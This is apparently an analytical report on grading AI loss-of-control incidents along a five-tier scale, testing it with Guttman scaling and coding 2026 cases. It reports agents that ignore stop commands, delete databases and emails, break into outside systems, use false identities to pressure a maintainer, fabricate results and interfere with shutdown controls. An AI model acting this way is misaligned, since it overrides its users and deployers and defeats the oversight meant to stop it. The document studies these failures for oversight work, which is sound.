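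Developers often take longer to notice a problem than to act on it. TechRadar reports that Anthropic took 72 days to detect that one of its models had sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police. OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm one involving its Gemini model. Of these three delays, only Anthropic's was plainly a delay in noticing, but it shows that a developer with a working off switch may not know to use it until long after the action is complete.

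A developer has control if it can shut off the agent, or the model behind it, and confirm from its own infrastructure that nothing is still running. It loses that control once a copy runs on somebody else's machine, because its server logs don't record what the copy does and shutting off the original doesn't stop it. The federal agencies tell operators to watch any channel through which an agent could copy a model's weights or run the model unmonitored.

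These means of control are easiest to tell apart when the user, the deployer and the developer are separate organisations. When a developer uses its own agents, one organisation fills all three roles.

### The government

A government depends mostly on companies for its information. The EU Code's reporting deadlines start only once the developer knows that its model was involved, so if a developer takes 72 days to find out, the government waits even longer. The delay over the Australian breach was 84 days, even though the breach affected a government service, Services Australia's Medicare portal.

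Testing gives governments another source of information. TechTarget's *News brief* reports that a NIST centre will evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before their public release. But it reports that some large technology companies hesitated to share sensitive information when the White House asked them about AI and cybersecurity. A test before release also can't show a government what a customer's agent is doing months later.

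A government's powers depend on its laws. It may be able to order a developer to withdraw a model, a data centre to cut the power or a bank to freeze payments. It may also be able to send inspectors, and it may have wider powers in an emergency. It exercises all these powers through people who have their own means of stopping the system, so its response time includes the time it takes to find the right people and get them to act.

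A government has lost control if it uses its strongest power and the system still continues past the point that matters, because nobody the government can compel is able to stop it. If a developer could stop the system but defies the order, the government has failed to enforce the law rather than lost control of the system, though the public may be in just as much danger.

The same government can also be a user or a deployer. Eurasia Review cites a political declaration on military AI that 47 states had endorsed by November 2023. The declaration commits them to being able to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. If an army can't deactivate its own logistics agent, that is a tier 2 event. It reaches tier 4 only if the state's legal and emergency powers fail as well.

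A government can turn a lapse into something worse by overreacting. Chin and colleagues imagine a border surveillance system that becomes too error-prone to rely on. The government feels it has lost control of the border and sends in a battle-ready force while engineers repair the system. The neighbouring state takes this as an act of aggression, so a modest, repairable fault could lead to a serious or irreparable conflict.

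### Can anyone lose control they never had?

Chin and colleagues mention an objection, which they attribute to Lee (2021), that people can't lose control because they never had it. The objection is weak for the office manager, who could direct the agent at nine in the morning, but much stronger for governments. A state that has no power to inspect or halt a private model doesn't lose control when the model misbehaves, because it had none before.

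Watson and Brezovec (2025), whom Chin and colleagues discuss, go further and argue that outsiders can only "perturb" a political or social system and that controlling one is a fantasy. Chin and colleagues think the disagreement is largely about framing. A shepherd with a dog doesn't command each sheep but can still get the flock into the pen. If imperfect steering counts as control, most governments have some control and can lose it.

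That answers the radical version but not the simpler one, since some parties can't steer even imperfectly. The clearest case is a developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. Before publishing, the developer can prevent every misuse of the weights by keeping them private. Afterward, it can't recall the copies, suspend them or see what they do. If it finds a flaw, it can release a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

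It makes more sense to say that a developer gives up control on the day it publishes a model's weights, because otherwise the test would put every agent running on downloaded weights at tier 3, even one that is doing what its user asked. Later events would be graded on the parties that still had some control. A company whose open-weight agent runs away may lose control as both user and deployer. With no developer to call, it would turn to whoever rents out the servers, or to the police. An incident record should note that the developer couldn't help, because this makes the event harder to stop, but the event did not cause the developer's loss of control.

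Such a developer may not have lost control in Chin and colleagues' sense. If it published the weights to get the model into as many hands as possible, it achieved its goal. A developer whose weights are stolen can't reach the copies either, but the theft defeats what it was trying to do.

The best reply to the objection is that a party can lose *potential* control. Chin and colleagues define control partly in terms of goals that are plausibly attainable, and they note that what is attainable changes. Sending a person to the moon was unattainable for most of history and became plausible in the mid-twentieth century, and a goal can also stop being attainable. Suppose a country has no law that allows it to halt a private model, but the model runs only in data centres on its territory, and its parliament could pass such a law within a month. If copies of the weights then spread to twenty other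 countries, the government has lost the option of halting the model by passing a law.

The problem with this reply is that potential control is easy to claim, since almost any state could do almost anything with enough time and motivation. The test's time limit helps, because we can ask which power the government would use, who would use it and how long it would take to put in place. If it would take a month, the government counts as a party to an event in which a model spread for a year, but not to one in which an agent ran unchecked for an afternoon, because it had no control over that agent to lose.

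If a government had neither actual nor potential control, graders should record that it had none, and its lack of control should not raise the event to tier 4. Otherwise, more incidents would count as tier 4 in countries with weaker laws.

### Can humanity be in control at all?

The objection is hardest to answer for humanity, because nobody is in charge of it. Chin and colleagues believe that humanity can still be in control, and explain how by comparing it with individuals and coordinated groups.

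An individual sets goals and runs the whole control loop alone, so no one else has to share their aims. The loop can fail because the person gets bad information, as when a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association gave harmful advice in 2023. It can also fail because the person's abilities have weakened. Chin and colleagues cite three randomised trials in which Liu and colleagues (2026) gave people an AI assistant and then withdrew it without warning. On fraction problems, these people solved 57% of the test questions, against 73% for people who had never had the assistant. A user whose skills have weakened in this way may be slower to notice that an agent is going wrong.

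A coordinated group, such as a company or a state, has to get many people to sense, decide and act together. It can have explicit objectives, but it may adopt the wrong ones. Chin and colleagues warn that when organisations take their strategy from AI-generated plans, their stated objectives can drift from what they value without any single decision being clearly wrong. A group can also have formal checks that its members don't properly carry out. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea launched a "Tank Day" promotion on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that an AI tool had reportedly produced. Seven people had taken part in a four-stage approval process, and some reportedly signed off without opening the attachments. The offending slogan was reportedly added later and never sent for approval. The company fired its chief executive.

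Humanity's goals emerge from culture, markets and the spread of ideas. Goal-setting at this scale might fail if more people came to accept that AI systems should succeed humanity, an idea that already has advocates. For the control loop, Chin and colleagues worry about states bringing AI into decisions about war because they fear their rivals are doing the same, and about humanity becoming less able to absorb shocks. By late 2025, three companies supplied an estimated 88% of the AI models that businesses used through programming interfaces, so a fault in one company's models could affect many organisations at once.

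The ozone layer is an example of humanity succeeding at control. Scientists noticed that chemicals called CFCs were thinning it, countries agreed to ban them, the bans took effect, and the layer began to recover. All three parts of the control loop worked, so humanity can control at least some things.

But states carried out those bans through a treaty. Chin and colleagues list the international system among the coordinated groups, so their best example of humanity in control is also an example of governments cooperating. Humanity's control is still real, but it is limited to what its institutions can do together on problems they can agree about.

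It is also slow. Chin and colleagues suggest that slowness may be an advantage when humanity sets its goals, because it leaves time to check whether a new goal does any good. But slowness is a serious weakness when the task is to stop something. Governments had years to negotiate over the ozone layer. If an agent copied itself across borders in a weekend, they would not have that time, and people would have to rely on whichever companies and states could act on their own.

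At tier 5, humanity collectively has lost control of a system only when no person, company, state or alliance can prevent, interrupt or contain what the system does before the damage is permanent. Humanity includes the developer with a working switch and the state with a data centre on its territory, so the test can't be whether the United Nations could pass a resolution in time. The test might not detect gradual disempowerment until very late, because gradual disempowerment can leave every off switch working.

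## Is an event always worse when a higher party loses control?

The order of the five tiers depends on two assumptions. The first, nesting, is that if a party has lost control, every party below it has too. The second, monotonic severity, is that each tier is worse than the one below. Either could be true without the other. Even if nesting always held, a tier 1 event in a hospital could do more harm than a tier 3 event in a software company.

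### Why the tiers often nest

Nesting is plausible because a higher party can often use a lower party's control. If the office manager has a working stop button, the administrator can ask the manager to press it, and the firm that trained the model can call the company and ask the same. So when a higher party has no options left, the parties below it usually have none either. Governments rely on this indirect control for nearly everything, since other people own most of the switches.

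Borrowing fails when the higher party doesn't know who has the switch, can't reach them in time or can't get them to cooperate. It is probably least reliable between the deployer and the developer. Chin and colleagues describe organisations as made up of smaller entities with their own goals, and the manager is part of the company in this way. But the company is a customer of the firm that trained the model, not part of it, and has its own servers, its own lawyers and perhaps its own reasons not to respond.

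### How many patterns fit the scale

If we record only whether each party kept or lost control, the five parties can produce 2⁵ = 32 patterns. Only six are cumulative: no losses, the user alone, the user and the deployer, and so on up to all five. The other 26 have no natural place on the scale.

Of the 26 non-cumulative patterns, 15 can't occur because they have humanity losing control while another party keeps it, and a loss at tier 5 includes everyone else's by definition. That leaves 17 possible patterns, 11 of which are non-cumulative. Nesting is therefore guaranteed at tier 5 and is an assumption only for the other four parties.

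The count also assumes that every party had control when the event began. A developer that had already published its model's weights, for example, had none. If graders can also enter "had none", each party has three possible entries and there are 243 patterns.

The grade is ambiguous for patterns that aren't cumulative. "Tier 3" can mean that the developer is the highest party to have lost control, as the five-tier scale defines it. It can also mean that the first three parties, counting up from the user, have lost control and the fourth has not. These readings agree on all six cumulative patterns and disagree on the other 26, each of which has a gap, meaning a party that kept control below one that lost it. A gap stops the count but doesn't change which party is the highest to have lost control.

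### The stolen model

In the stolen-model case, the thief has full control of the copy as both user and deployer, while the developer has none. RAND, a research organisation that has studied how to protect model weights, warns that stealing them would give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

If the police can find the machine, the government still has control too. The event is then tier 3 on the highest-party reading, but tier 0 if we count up from the user, which would mean that nobody had lost control. If the police can't find the machine, the event is tier 4 on the first reading and still tier 0 on the second. Even if the thief is attacking a hospital, the event can't reach tier 5 on either reading while the thief can turn the machine off, because the thief is part of humanity.

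When someone steals a model's weights, the model has not malfunctioned. Uuk and colleagues call a system aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives the party intends to pursue, and in this sense the stolen copy is aligned to the thief. How much harm it does depends mostly on what the thief wants. But the same parties would lose control whether the thief was a curious student or a gang planning extortion, so both thefts would be assigned the same tier.

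*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* separates two losses in a theft like this. The developer loses its intellectual property, while society may face the uncontrolled spread of a dangerous system. We can't infer much about the size of one loss from the size of the other, since a model that was very expensive to train might be fairly harmless in a thief's hands.

The highest-party reading at least identifies the right people to call in this case. A tier 3 grade suggests calling the government next, which here means the police, while counting up from the user would lead us to call the thief.

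In other cases, the highest-party reading leads to calling the wrong party. Suppose the office company runs its purchasing agent on its own servers, and the developer's remote cut-off has stopped working. The agent ignores the manager, but the administrator can still suspend it. The highest-party reading makes this tier 3 because the developer has lost control, so the next call would go to the government, even though the agent is only buying paper. Counting up from the manager gives tier 1, so the next call would go to the administrator, who can suspend the agent within a minute.

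These cases differ in whether the party with control wants to help. Neither reading includes that, so neither is safe to rely on when deciding whom to call if the pattern has a gap.

### Guttman's test of a cumulative order

A few odd cases would not matter much if nearly all real events were cumulative. Guttman scaling is a standard way to check this in social science. Louis Guttman (1950), in *Measurement and Prediction*, explained it with a quiz of three questions, which 80%, 40% and 10% of people answer correctly. In a perfect scale, everyone who gets a harder question right also gets the easier ones right. So 10% of people score three, 30% score two, 40% score one and 20% score zero, and we can work out from a person's score which questions they got right.

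We can likewise ask whether knowing how many parties lost control in an event is enough to identify them. Guttman's formula for the number of patterns that fit a perfect scale is the total number of answer categories, minus the number of questions, plus one. Five parties with two possible entries each give 10 − 5 + 1 = 6 patterns, as before.

Real data rarely fit perfectly, so Guttman measured the fit with a coefficient of reproducibility:

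coefficient of reproducibility = 1 − (errors ÷ total codings)

A coding is one entry for one party in one event. An error is a coding we would predict wrongly from the number of losses. The customary threshold is 0.90, which Guttman describes as arbitrary.

The table applies this to ten invented events. A dash means that the party kept control.

| Invented events | User | Deployer | Developer | Government | Humanity | Errors per event |
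|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 agents that an administrator suspended | Lost | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| 3 agents that only the developer could cut off | Lost | Lost | – | – | – | 0 |
| 1 agent that stopped only after a government order | Lost | Lost | Lost | – | – | 0 |
| 1 stolen model | – | – | Lost | – | – | 2 |
| 1 agent on a company's own servers, with a broken remote cut-off | Lost | – | Lost | – | – | 2 |

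One party lost control of the stolen model. The scale predicts that it was the user, but it was the developer, which counts as two errors, one for each party. Two parties lost control of the agent on the company's servers. The scale predicts the user and the deployer, but they were the user and the developer, which adds two more errors. Ten events coded for five parties give 50 codings, so the coefficient is 1 − 4/50 = 0.92, and the five-tier scale passes.

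### Why a pass would mean little

Twenty of those 50 codings are for governments and humanity, which lost control in none of the events, so these codings could not produce errors. If we leave them out, the same four errors are spread over 30 codings, and the coefficient falls to 0.87, below the threshold. Guttman warned that if 80% of people give the same answer to a question, we can predict at least 80% of the answers to it whether or not the questions form a scale. He therefore advised including questions that split people about evenly. A register of AI incidents can't follow that advice, because governments and humanity rarely lose control.

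Events with no cumulative order would be expected to score almost as well as the invented data. *Estimating chance reproducibility in Guttman Scaling* (Kenny, 1977) proposes two ways to estimate how much reproducibility arises by chance, one of which assumes that the items are independent. Under that assumption, each party loses control as often as in the table, but its losses fall at random among the events. About 22% of events would then have a pattern that doesn't fit the cumulative order, with two errors each. Ten events would average 4.4 errors, for a coefficient of 0.91, which would also pass.

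The table shows hardly any sign of nesting between the developer and the deployer. The deployer lost control in one of the three events in which the developer did, and in three of the seven in which the developer didn't. If anything, the deployer was slightly less likely to lose control when the developer did, yet the coefficient is above 0.90.

A coefficient of scalability deals with part of the problem by measuring how much the scale improves on guessing the most common entry for each party. *Example of a Guttman Scale Analysis*, from California State University, Northridge (CSUN), divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible. In the invented table, guessing that the user always loses control and that nobody else does gives eight errors. The scale gives half as many, so it scores 0.50. Leaving out the top two columns doesn't change this result, because they add no errors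 to either count. Linacre (2000), in *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data*, reports a suggested minimum of 0.60 to 0.65 for this coefficient, so the scale fails this test.

Even that verdict depends on how we count errors. We could compare each event with the nearest cumulative pattern instead of predicting it from the number of losses. The stolen model would then count as one error, because it is one entry away from having no losses. The agent on the company's servers would also count as one. With two errors, reproducibility rises to 0.96 and scalability to 0.75, and the scale passes both tests. Linacre notes that conventions for counting errors differ, since some software sorts cases strictly by score, while Guttman rearranged them to keep errors low. He concludes that these coefficients are of little use for judging data quality. Anyone who publishes one for AI incidents should say how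 they counted errors.

Ten events are also far too few. Guttman calculated that with 100 people, five questions and random errors, the coefficient could be off by as much as 0.04. He preferred at least ten questions with two answers each, and thought that four or five questions with lopsided answers gave little assurance. Adding events would increase the sample size, but the five-tier scale would still have only five parties, which correspond to Guttman's questions.

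According to the encyclopedia entry *Guttman Scale*, researchers now almost never use Guttman's method to build attitude scales. It is still useful here because it involves examining the errors closely. Guttman distinguished random errors from recurring patterns that don't fit the scale, which suggest another variable in the data. If most of the errors in a real register came from stolen models, that variable would probably be whether the person in control was hostile. Recording it separately would be more useful than arguing over whether a theft belongs at tier 3.

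He also found that questions about satisfaction with Army life formed a scale for Air Force combat units but not for men in the Air Force's technical schools, whose camp life was too different. In such a case, he argued, the groups differ in kind, and we can't rank one above the other. Likewise, the five tiers might form a good scale for customers' runaway agents but a poor one for thefts. We could then use the tiers to rank one runaway agent against another, but not a runaway agent against a theft.

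A pass would not show that higher tiers are worse, either. Guttman's method orders questions by how often people get them right. Applied to incidents, it could show that developers lose control less often than users, and mostly in events where users have lost it too, but an event can be rare without being severe.

### Pairs of events that break the order

Monotonic severity is easier to test, because one clear counterexample is enough to show that it doesn't always hold.

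A nurse tells an AI agent that manages an infusion pump to stop raising a patient's dose, but the agent keeps raising it. The nurse calls the hospital pharmacy, where a pharmacist can lock the pump in seconds. The pharmacist decides to read the patient's chart first, and the patient dies. The hospital had a working lock and enough time to use it, so only the nurse lost control and the event is tier 1. A stricter grader might put it at tier 2 because the hospital's decision-making failed.

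On the same day, a developer finds that it can't stop some agents it is testing. It regains control within an hour, but by then the agents have posted several hundred pages of dull test results on a public website, and other people have saved copies. The developer can't undo that, so the event is a loss, not just a lapse, and belongs in tier 3. It ranks above the patient's death on this scale, whichever grader we follow.

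Real events can also combine a high tier with modest damage. In July 2026, OpenAI failed to contain its own models, and they broke into Hugging Face. A policy lawyer quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong* said that the damage "appears to have been limited", but that we may not be so lucky next time. His warning is a good reason to take the event seriously, but it concerns what could have happened rather than the damage done.

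A higher-tier event can also do less harm than a lower-tier one because parties at the same tier vary enormously in size. In a tier 4 event, an agent in a country of 100,000 people keeps sending out incorrect parking fines. The town hall, its contractor, the developer and the national government all fail to stop it, and after a week a neighbouring country cuts the power to the data centre where it runs. In a tier 3 event, a developer loses the ability to correct or withdraw an assistant that a billion people use. The assistant gives dangerous advice about medicines for a day, until a government orders the data centres to shut it down. If one user in ten thousand comes to harm, that is 100,000 people, as many as live in the small country.

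Four things vary independently in these examples: who has lost control, how badly the event harms each person, how many people it harms and how long it lasts. The tier depends only on who has lost control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix and colleagues, instead reserves its gravest category for events that are maximally severe and permanent. Multiplying the tier by the number of people affected would not fix the five-tier scale, because the tiers are ranks. Tier 4 is not twice tier 2, so the product would have no meaning.

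The system's behaviour also matters. Uuk and colleagues argue that a system that actively resists correction is qualitatively harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. A purchasing agent that hides from its administrator may be more worrying than a confused one that its developer can't reach, even though the first case is in a lower tier.

Even scenarios in which AI systems escape everyone's control vary in severity, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which adds that experts disagree about whether the worst of them, human extinction, is plausible. A system that only ordered paper, but that nobody could ever switch off, would be at tier 5, the top tier, along with extinction.

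### The best case for the order

Severity could still be monotonic if the scale ranked only the loss of control and left other harms to other scales. This fits a view reported by Barrett and colleagues, that loss of control is itself a harm. The death in the hospital would then involve a small loss of control and a separate, terrible loss of life. This is coherent, but a higher grade would no longer mean a worse event overall, as most readers of a severity scale will assume.

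A better defence of the scale is that each step up leaves fewer parties able to correct the error. Higher tiers could then be worse on average, even though some lower-tier events are worse than some higher-tier ones.

To see how strong the effect could be, suppose that each party that still has control has an even chance, independent of the others, of using it before serious damage is done. The event then becomes serious only if all of them fail.

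| Tier | Parties still in control | Chance that none of them acts in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 in 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 in 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 in 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 5 | 0 | Certain |

If serious damage were equally bad in every case, expected severity would double with each tier. The real increase might be steeper, because the parties near the top are the slowest to act. Losing a user who could have stopped the agent in seconds matters less if an administrator can stop it in minutes, but no one can quickly take over from the developer.

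The assumption of independence is doubtful, however. The administrator and the developer may both rely on the same faulty log, in which case both would fail because of one error. Humanity isn't really a separate rescuer either, since it acts through companies and states. The calculation also works only for cumulative patterns. In the stolen-model case, four of the five parties still have control, but the thief fills two of those four roles.

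The calculation also leaves out parties that aren't on the scale, even though they can be the first to report an event. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face announced the July attack on its systems days before OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. An event may therefore be less dangerous than its tier suggests if the victim is quick to notice it.

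This defence supports the scale mainly as a forecast. While an event is under way, nobody knows how much harm it will do, and the number of parties who can still stop it helps us estimate that. Once the event is over, we can count the deaths and financial losses, and the tier adds nothing to our knowledge of how bad it was. It would be reasonable to use the five-tier scale to decide which of two ongoing events to deal with first, but it would be a mistake to rank past events with it.

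### What evidence the defence needs

To check whether expected severity rises with the tier, investigators would need to record early in each event, say after the first hour, who had lost control, and later compare that with the eventual harm. If they assigned the tier only afterwards, the harm might lead them to choose a higher one. Ideally, one group would grade the loss of control and another would measure the harm, without seeing each other's results. Investigators would also need to compare similar systems, because an agent with access to a bank is more dangerous than one that buys paper, regardless of who has lost control of it.

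They would also need to know how often each party stops an event after the parties below it have failed. Companies could measure some of this in drills with harmless test agents. If developers stopped nine in ten of the agents that had defeated their deployers, that would support ranking a developer's loss of control well above a deployer's. If developers stopped hardly any, because the same methods usually defeated them too, there would be little reason to rank the two losses far apart.

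Evidence will be hardest to get for the worst events. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* notes that no catastrophic loss of control has ever occurred, so there is no record from which to estimate a rate. Uuk and colleagues add that in the most severe scenarios, people may be unable to detect the incident, trace it to its cause or recover from it. A register would then omit the most severe events.

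Rare catastrophes make average harm hard to measure even at tier 3. If one developer-tier event in a thousand were catastrophic, a register of 50 such events would have about a 95% chance of containing none. The average harm recorded for tier 3 could then be lower than for tier 1, even though its true expected harm was far higher. Within a few years, investigators could realistically test whether ordinary, recoverable harm rises with each of the bottom three tiers. For catastrophic harm, and for the top two tiers, the order will have to rest on arguments like the one about how many parties are left to help.

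## Where do the recorded incidents fall on the scale?

Several organisations keep registers of AI incidents, but none appears to record which of the five parties lost control, so graders have to work that out from published accounts. Where the recorded incidents fall on the scale also depends on how each register collects them, since one built from users' complaints will mostly contain cases in which users lost control.

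### What the registers contain

The Loss of Control Observatory keeps the largest running count of loss-of-control incidents. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has run the observatory since November 2025, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice the June number. By late August the total for the year had passed 1,600.

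The Observatory finds its cases in posts on X. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how the prototype worked. The researchers looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour such as ignoring a direct instruction. They collected posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a shared chat. One language model removed the obviously irrelevant posts, and a second scored the rest from 0 to 9 on the strength of the evidence. The researchers kept posts that scored at least 5, then merged duplicates and excluded tests and experiments.

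Between October 2025 and March 2026, this process reduced 3,391,950 posts to 698 incidents. Of these, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest passing score, so raising the threshold by one point would have cut the total to 182. Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9. The trend is more informative than the total. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues caution that more capable models, wider use of agents and changes in reporting could each explain the rise.

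The score measures how good the evidence of scheming is, not whether anyone lost control. In one of the 698 incidents, an AI admitted to inventing the results of a trading test "to sound authoritative". Its user could presumably have closed the session at any time. Some of the 1,600 incidents would therefore not even reach tier 1.

The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database is far smaller, with 30 incidents recorded since 2022, according to ITWeb. They include unauthorised deletions, cyber intrusions, financial transactions and agents interfering with shutdown controls. ITWeb does not give the criteria for including a case. The Observatory records ten times as many incidents in a month, so the Vienna database must be much more selective or draw on a much narrower search, and its total is a poor guide to how common such incidents are.

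*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) has 487 sourced records of events disclosed between 2022 and 2026, and separates harm that happened from harm that somebody showed to be possible. It counts a coding agent's reported deletion of a live database on the Replit platform as real harm. Researchers also showed that they could make Microsoft's office assistant leak data, but the registry lists this as a demonstration because nobody had documented harm to a customer. The five-tier scale needs the same distinction, since a demonstration shows only that someone could lose control.

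METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly and deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, took 18 of them from its own tests and 24 from public documents, nearly all published by Anthropic. Companies shared the other two anonymously. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

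The security company Manifold keeps a ledger of harmful agent actions that the operator did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the ledger held 59 publicly reported incidents on 30 October 2026, and that companies took a median of 70 days to disclose them.

| Register | Cases | Source of the cases | Losses it is likely to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
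| Loss of Control Observatory | Over 1,600 in 2026 by late August | Users' posts on X | Users' |
| Vienna Agentic Incidents Database | 30 since 2022 | Not given by ITWeb | Unclear |
| *The Agent Incident Registry* | 487 since 2022 | Public disclosures, including demonstrations | Mixed |
| METR | 44 | Its own tests and developers' reports | Testers' and developers' |
| Manifold | 59 by 30 October 2026 | Public reports of incidents | Operators' |

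All of these may be small samples. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* cites an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Many of these are not public, but some are ordinary internal tests, so the figure is not a count of losses of control.

### Why users' reports fill the lowest tier

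A person who posts a screenshot of a misbehaving agent is usually the agent's user. The screenshot shows what happened in that user's session, but rarely whether an administrator or the developer could have stepped in. A grader can confirm only that the user lost control, so the case goes into tier 1 by default.

Losses higher on the scale are also less likely to appear on X. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that confidentiality may prevent developers working inside companies from sharing transcripts, which hides many deployers' losses. Their method also excludes tests and experiments, and the best-known 2026 cases of a developer losing control happened during tests. This exclusion makes sense in a study of everyday use, but it removes much of tier 3.

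Suppose that in one month 1,000 events stop at tier 1 and 100 reach tier 2. If a tenth of the tier 1 events appear on X but only a hundredth of the tier 2 events do, the register will contain 100 tier 1 cases and one tier 2 case. The ratio of tier 1 to tier 2 events would be 100 to 1 in the register but 10 to 1 in reality.

Even within tier 1, coding agents are probably over-represented because, according to Eastern Eye, most of this year's reports came from software developers using AI at work. A patient who gets strange advice from a health assistant may not recognise it as an incident, and may not have an account on X.

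The Observatory's figures are still useful because they can show changes in behaviour that the five-tier scale would miss. Arab48's *تزايد حوادث فقدان السيطرة على أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that most of the recorded incidents did little harm, but the share in the more serious categories has been rising, especially for deception. If agents are deceiving their users more skilfully, the problem is getting worse even though the cases may all stay at tier 1.

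### Cases in which a user or deployer lost control

To code a case, we need to know who set the limit that the agent broke, who lost control, who noticed and who stopped it. Published accounts seldom include all four facts.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe the recorded case closest to the office manager's. An agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, had access to a user's email. It deleted or archived hundreds of messages while ignoring repeated commands to stop. The user set the limit, noticed the breach and lost control, at least for a time.

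The gym case is harder to code. An Australian's personal OpenClaw agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a popular morning class so that its user could have the place. The agent later apologised, but couldn't put the stranger back. Nobody seems to have told the agent to leave other people's bookings alone, but most people would consider that obvious, so the limit was implicit. The user didn't know about the removal when it happened and so couldn't have stopped it, which makes the failure one of sensing. Somebody at the gym was probably best placed to restore the booking.

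In the PocketOS case, a deployer lost control. PocketOS makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, said that a Cursor coding agent running on an Anthropic model deleted the firm's live database and backups in nine seconds. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* reports that the agent was supposed to work only in a test environment. PocketOS set that limit and noticed the loss. Its hosting provider, Railway, which has no tier on the scale, later recovered the data and changed its system so that customers can undo such deletions for 48 hours.

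This event shows a problem with testing control by whether a party could have acted in time. The deletion took nine seconds, too fast for PocketOS, Anthropic or any government to interrupt. If Railway had been unable to recover the data, the damage would have been permanent and nobody could have stopped it, so a literal reading of the test would put the loss of a car rental database at tier 5.

We can avoid that result by recording "no role" for any party whose control the event never tested. A party has no role if it ran no part of the operation, nobody called on it, and the event was over before anyone could sensibly have called on it. Governments and humanity had no role in the PocketOS deletion.

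ITPro also mentions a breach at Meta in which a software engineer followed an agent's advice without questioning it. The engineer was free to ignore the advice, so on that description nobody lost control of the agent and the event doesn't belong on the scale. A register of AI-related breaches could still reasonably include it.

### A government body as the operator

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute ran advanced agents through a cybersecurity challenge. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that the institute later found 19 unauthorised actions against real projects and people in 10 of its 122 runs. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Investigators found no resulting harm.

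Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but Eurasia Review warns against reading this as a failure rate for products on sale. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to see what the models could do at their most capable. According to Arab48, the models were Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The institute set the task and its limits, so it was both user and deployer. It is fairer to record the incident as a loss at tier 2 than as a lapse, because the institute was lucky that the maintainer kept the code out of the project. It couldn't have counted on a stranger's good judgement, and luck doesn't count as control. A lenient grader could still call it a lapse, since the institute also noticed the problem and ended the runs within an hour.

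The case stays at tier 2 even though the institute is part of the British government, because the institute lost control only of agents it was running.

### Cases in which a developer lost control

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare portal run by the government agency Services Australia. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, a delay of 84 days according to TechRadar. OpenAI had presumably given the agent a task that did not include entering the portal, and Services Australia had its own rules about who could use it. If anyone stopped the agent in June, it was probably OpenAI, since it had not yet told the government.

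Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026). *"Потеря контроля" над ИИ* (Profile, 2026), a Russian account of the summer's incidents, reports that Anthropic found the cases only when it reviewed its models' behaviour after OpenAI's disclosures. Because the tests were set up wrongly, control failed at prevention, before the agents did anything. Nobody noticed until long afterwards, which suggests that nobody interrupted the agents either.

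OpenAI's agents also took over DseWiki, a 25-year-old German programming site. Euronews' *rogue openai agents hijacked a german wiki and it stayed secret* (2026) reports that the agents had permission to read the site but not to write on it. They made more than 18,000 posts there, including some about hiding from people. An outside research group, the Nightingale Collective, discovered the breach.

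*IST's What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, stresses that nobody had specifically authorised the actions in the Hugging Face, Anthropic and AI Security Institute incidents. This is a weaker claim than saying somebody had forbidden them. Most of the limits in these cases were probably implicit, as they were at the gym. A company that wants to play down an incident can therefore always argue that it never set the limit.

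Google's role in the breach involving its Gemini model depends on who was running the system. If an outside firm was testing the model, that firm was the user and deployer, and Google was only the developer. If Google was running the test, it filled all three roles.

### The cases in a table

The table codes eight of these events. AISI is the AI Security Institute. Where an organisation filled more than one role, its loss appears under each role.

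| Event | User | Deployer | Developer | Government | Humanity | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted emails | Lost | No role | No role | No role | No role | 1 |
| Gym waiting list | Lost | No role | No role | No role | No role | 1 |
| PocketOS database | Lost | Lost | No role | No role | No role | 2 |
| AISI test runs | Lost | Lost | No role | No role | No role | 2 |
| Medicare portal | Lost | Lost | Lost | No role | No role | 3 |
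| Anthropic's three breaches | Lost | Lost | Lost | No role | No role | 3 |
| German wiki | Lost | Lost | Lost | No role | No role | 3 |
| Hugging Face breach | Lost | Lost | Lost | No role | No role | 3 |

The word "kept" doesn't appear in the table because published accounts describe the parties that failed and hardly ever report whether the next party up could have stopped the agent. If the agent that deleted the emails was running on an Anthropic model, Anthropic might have been able to cut it off, but nobody is known to have asked.

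To calculate Guttman's coefficient of reproducibility, we have to decide how to treat "no role". If we treat it as "not lost", all eight events are cumulative, with no errors in 40 codings, so the coefficient is 1.00.

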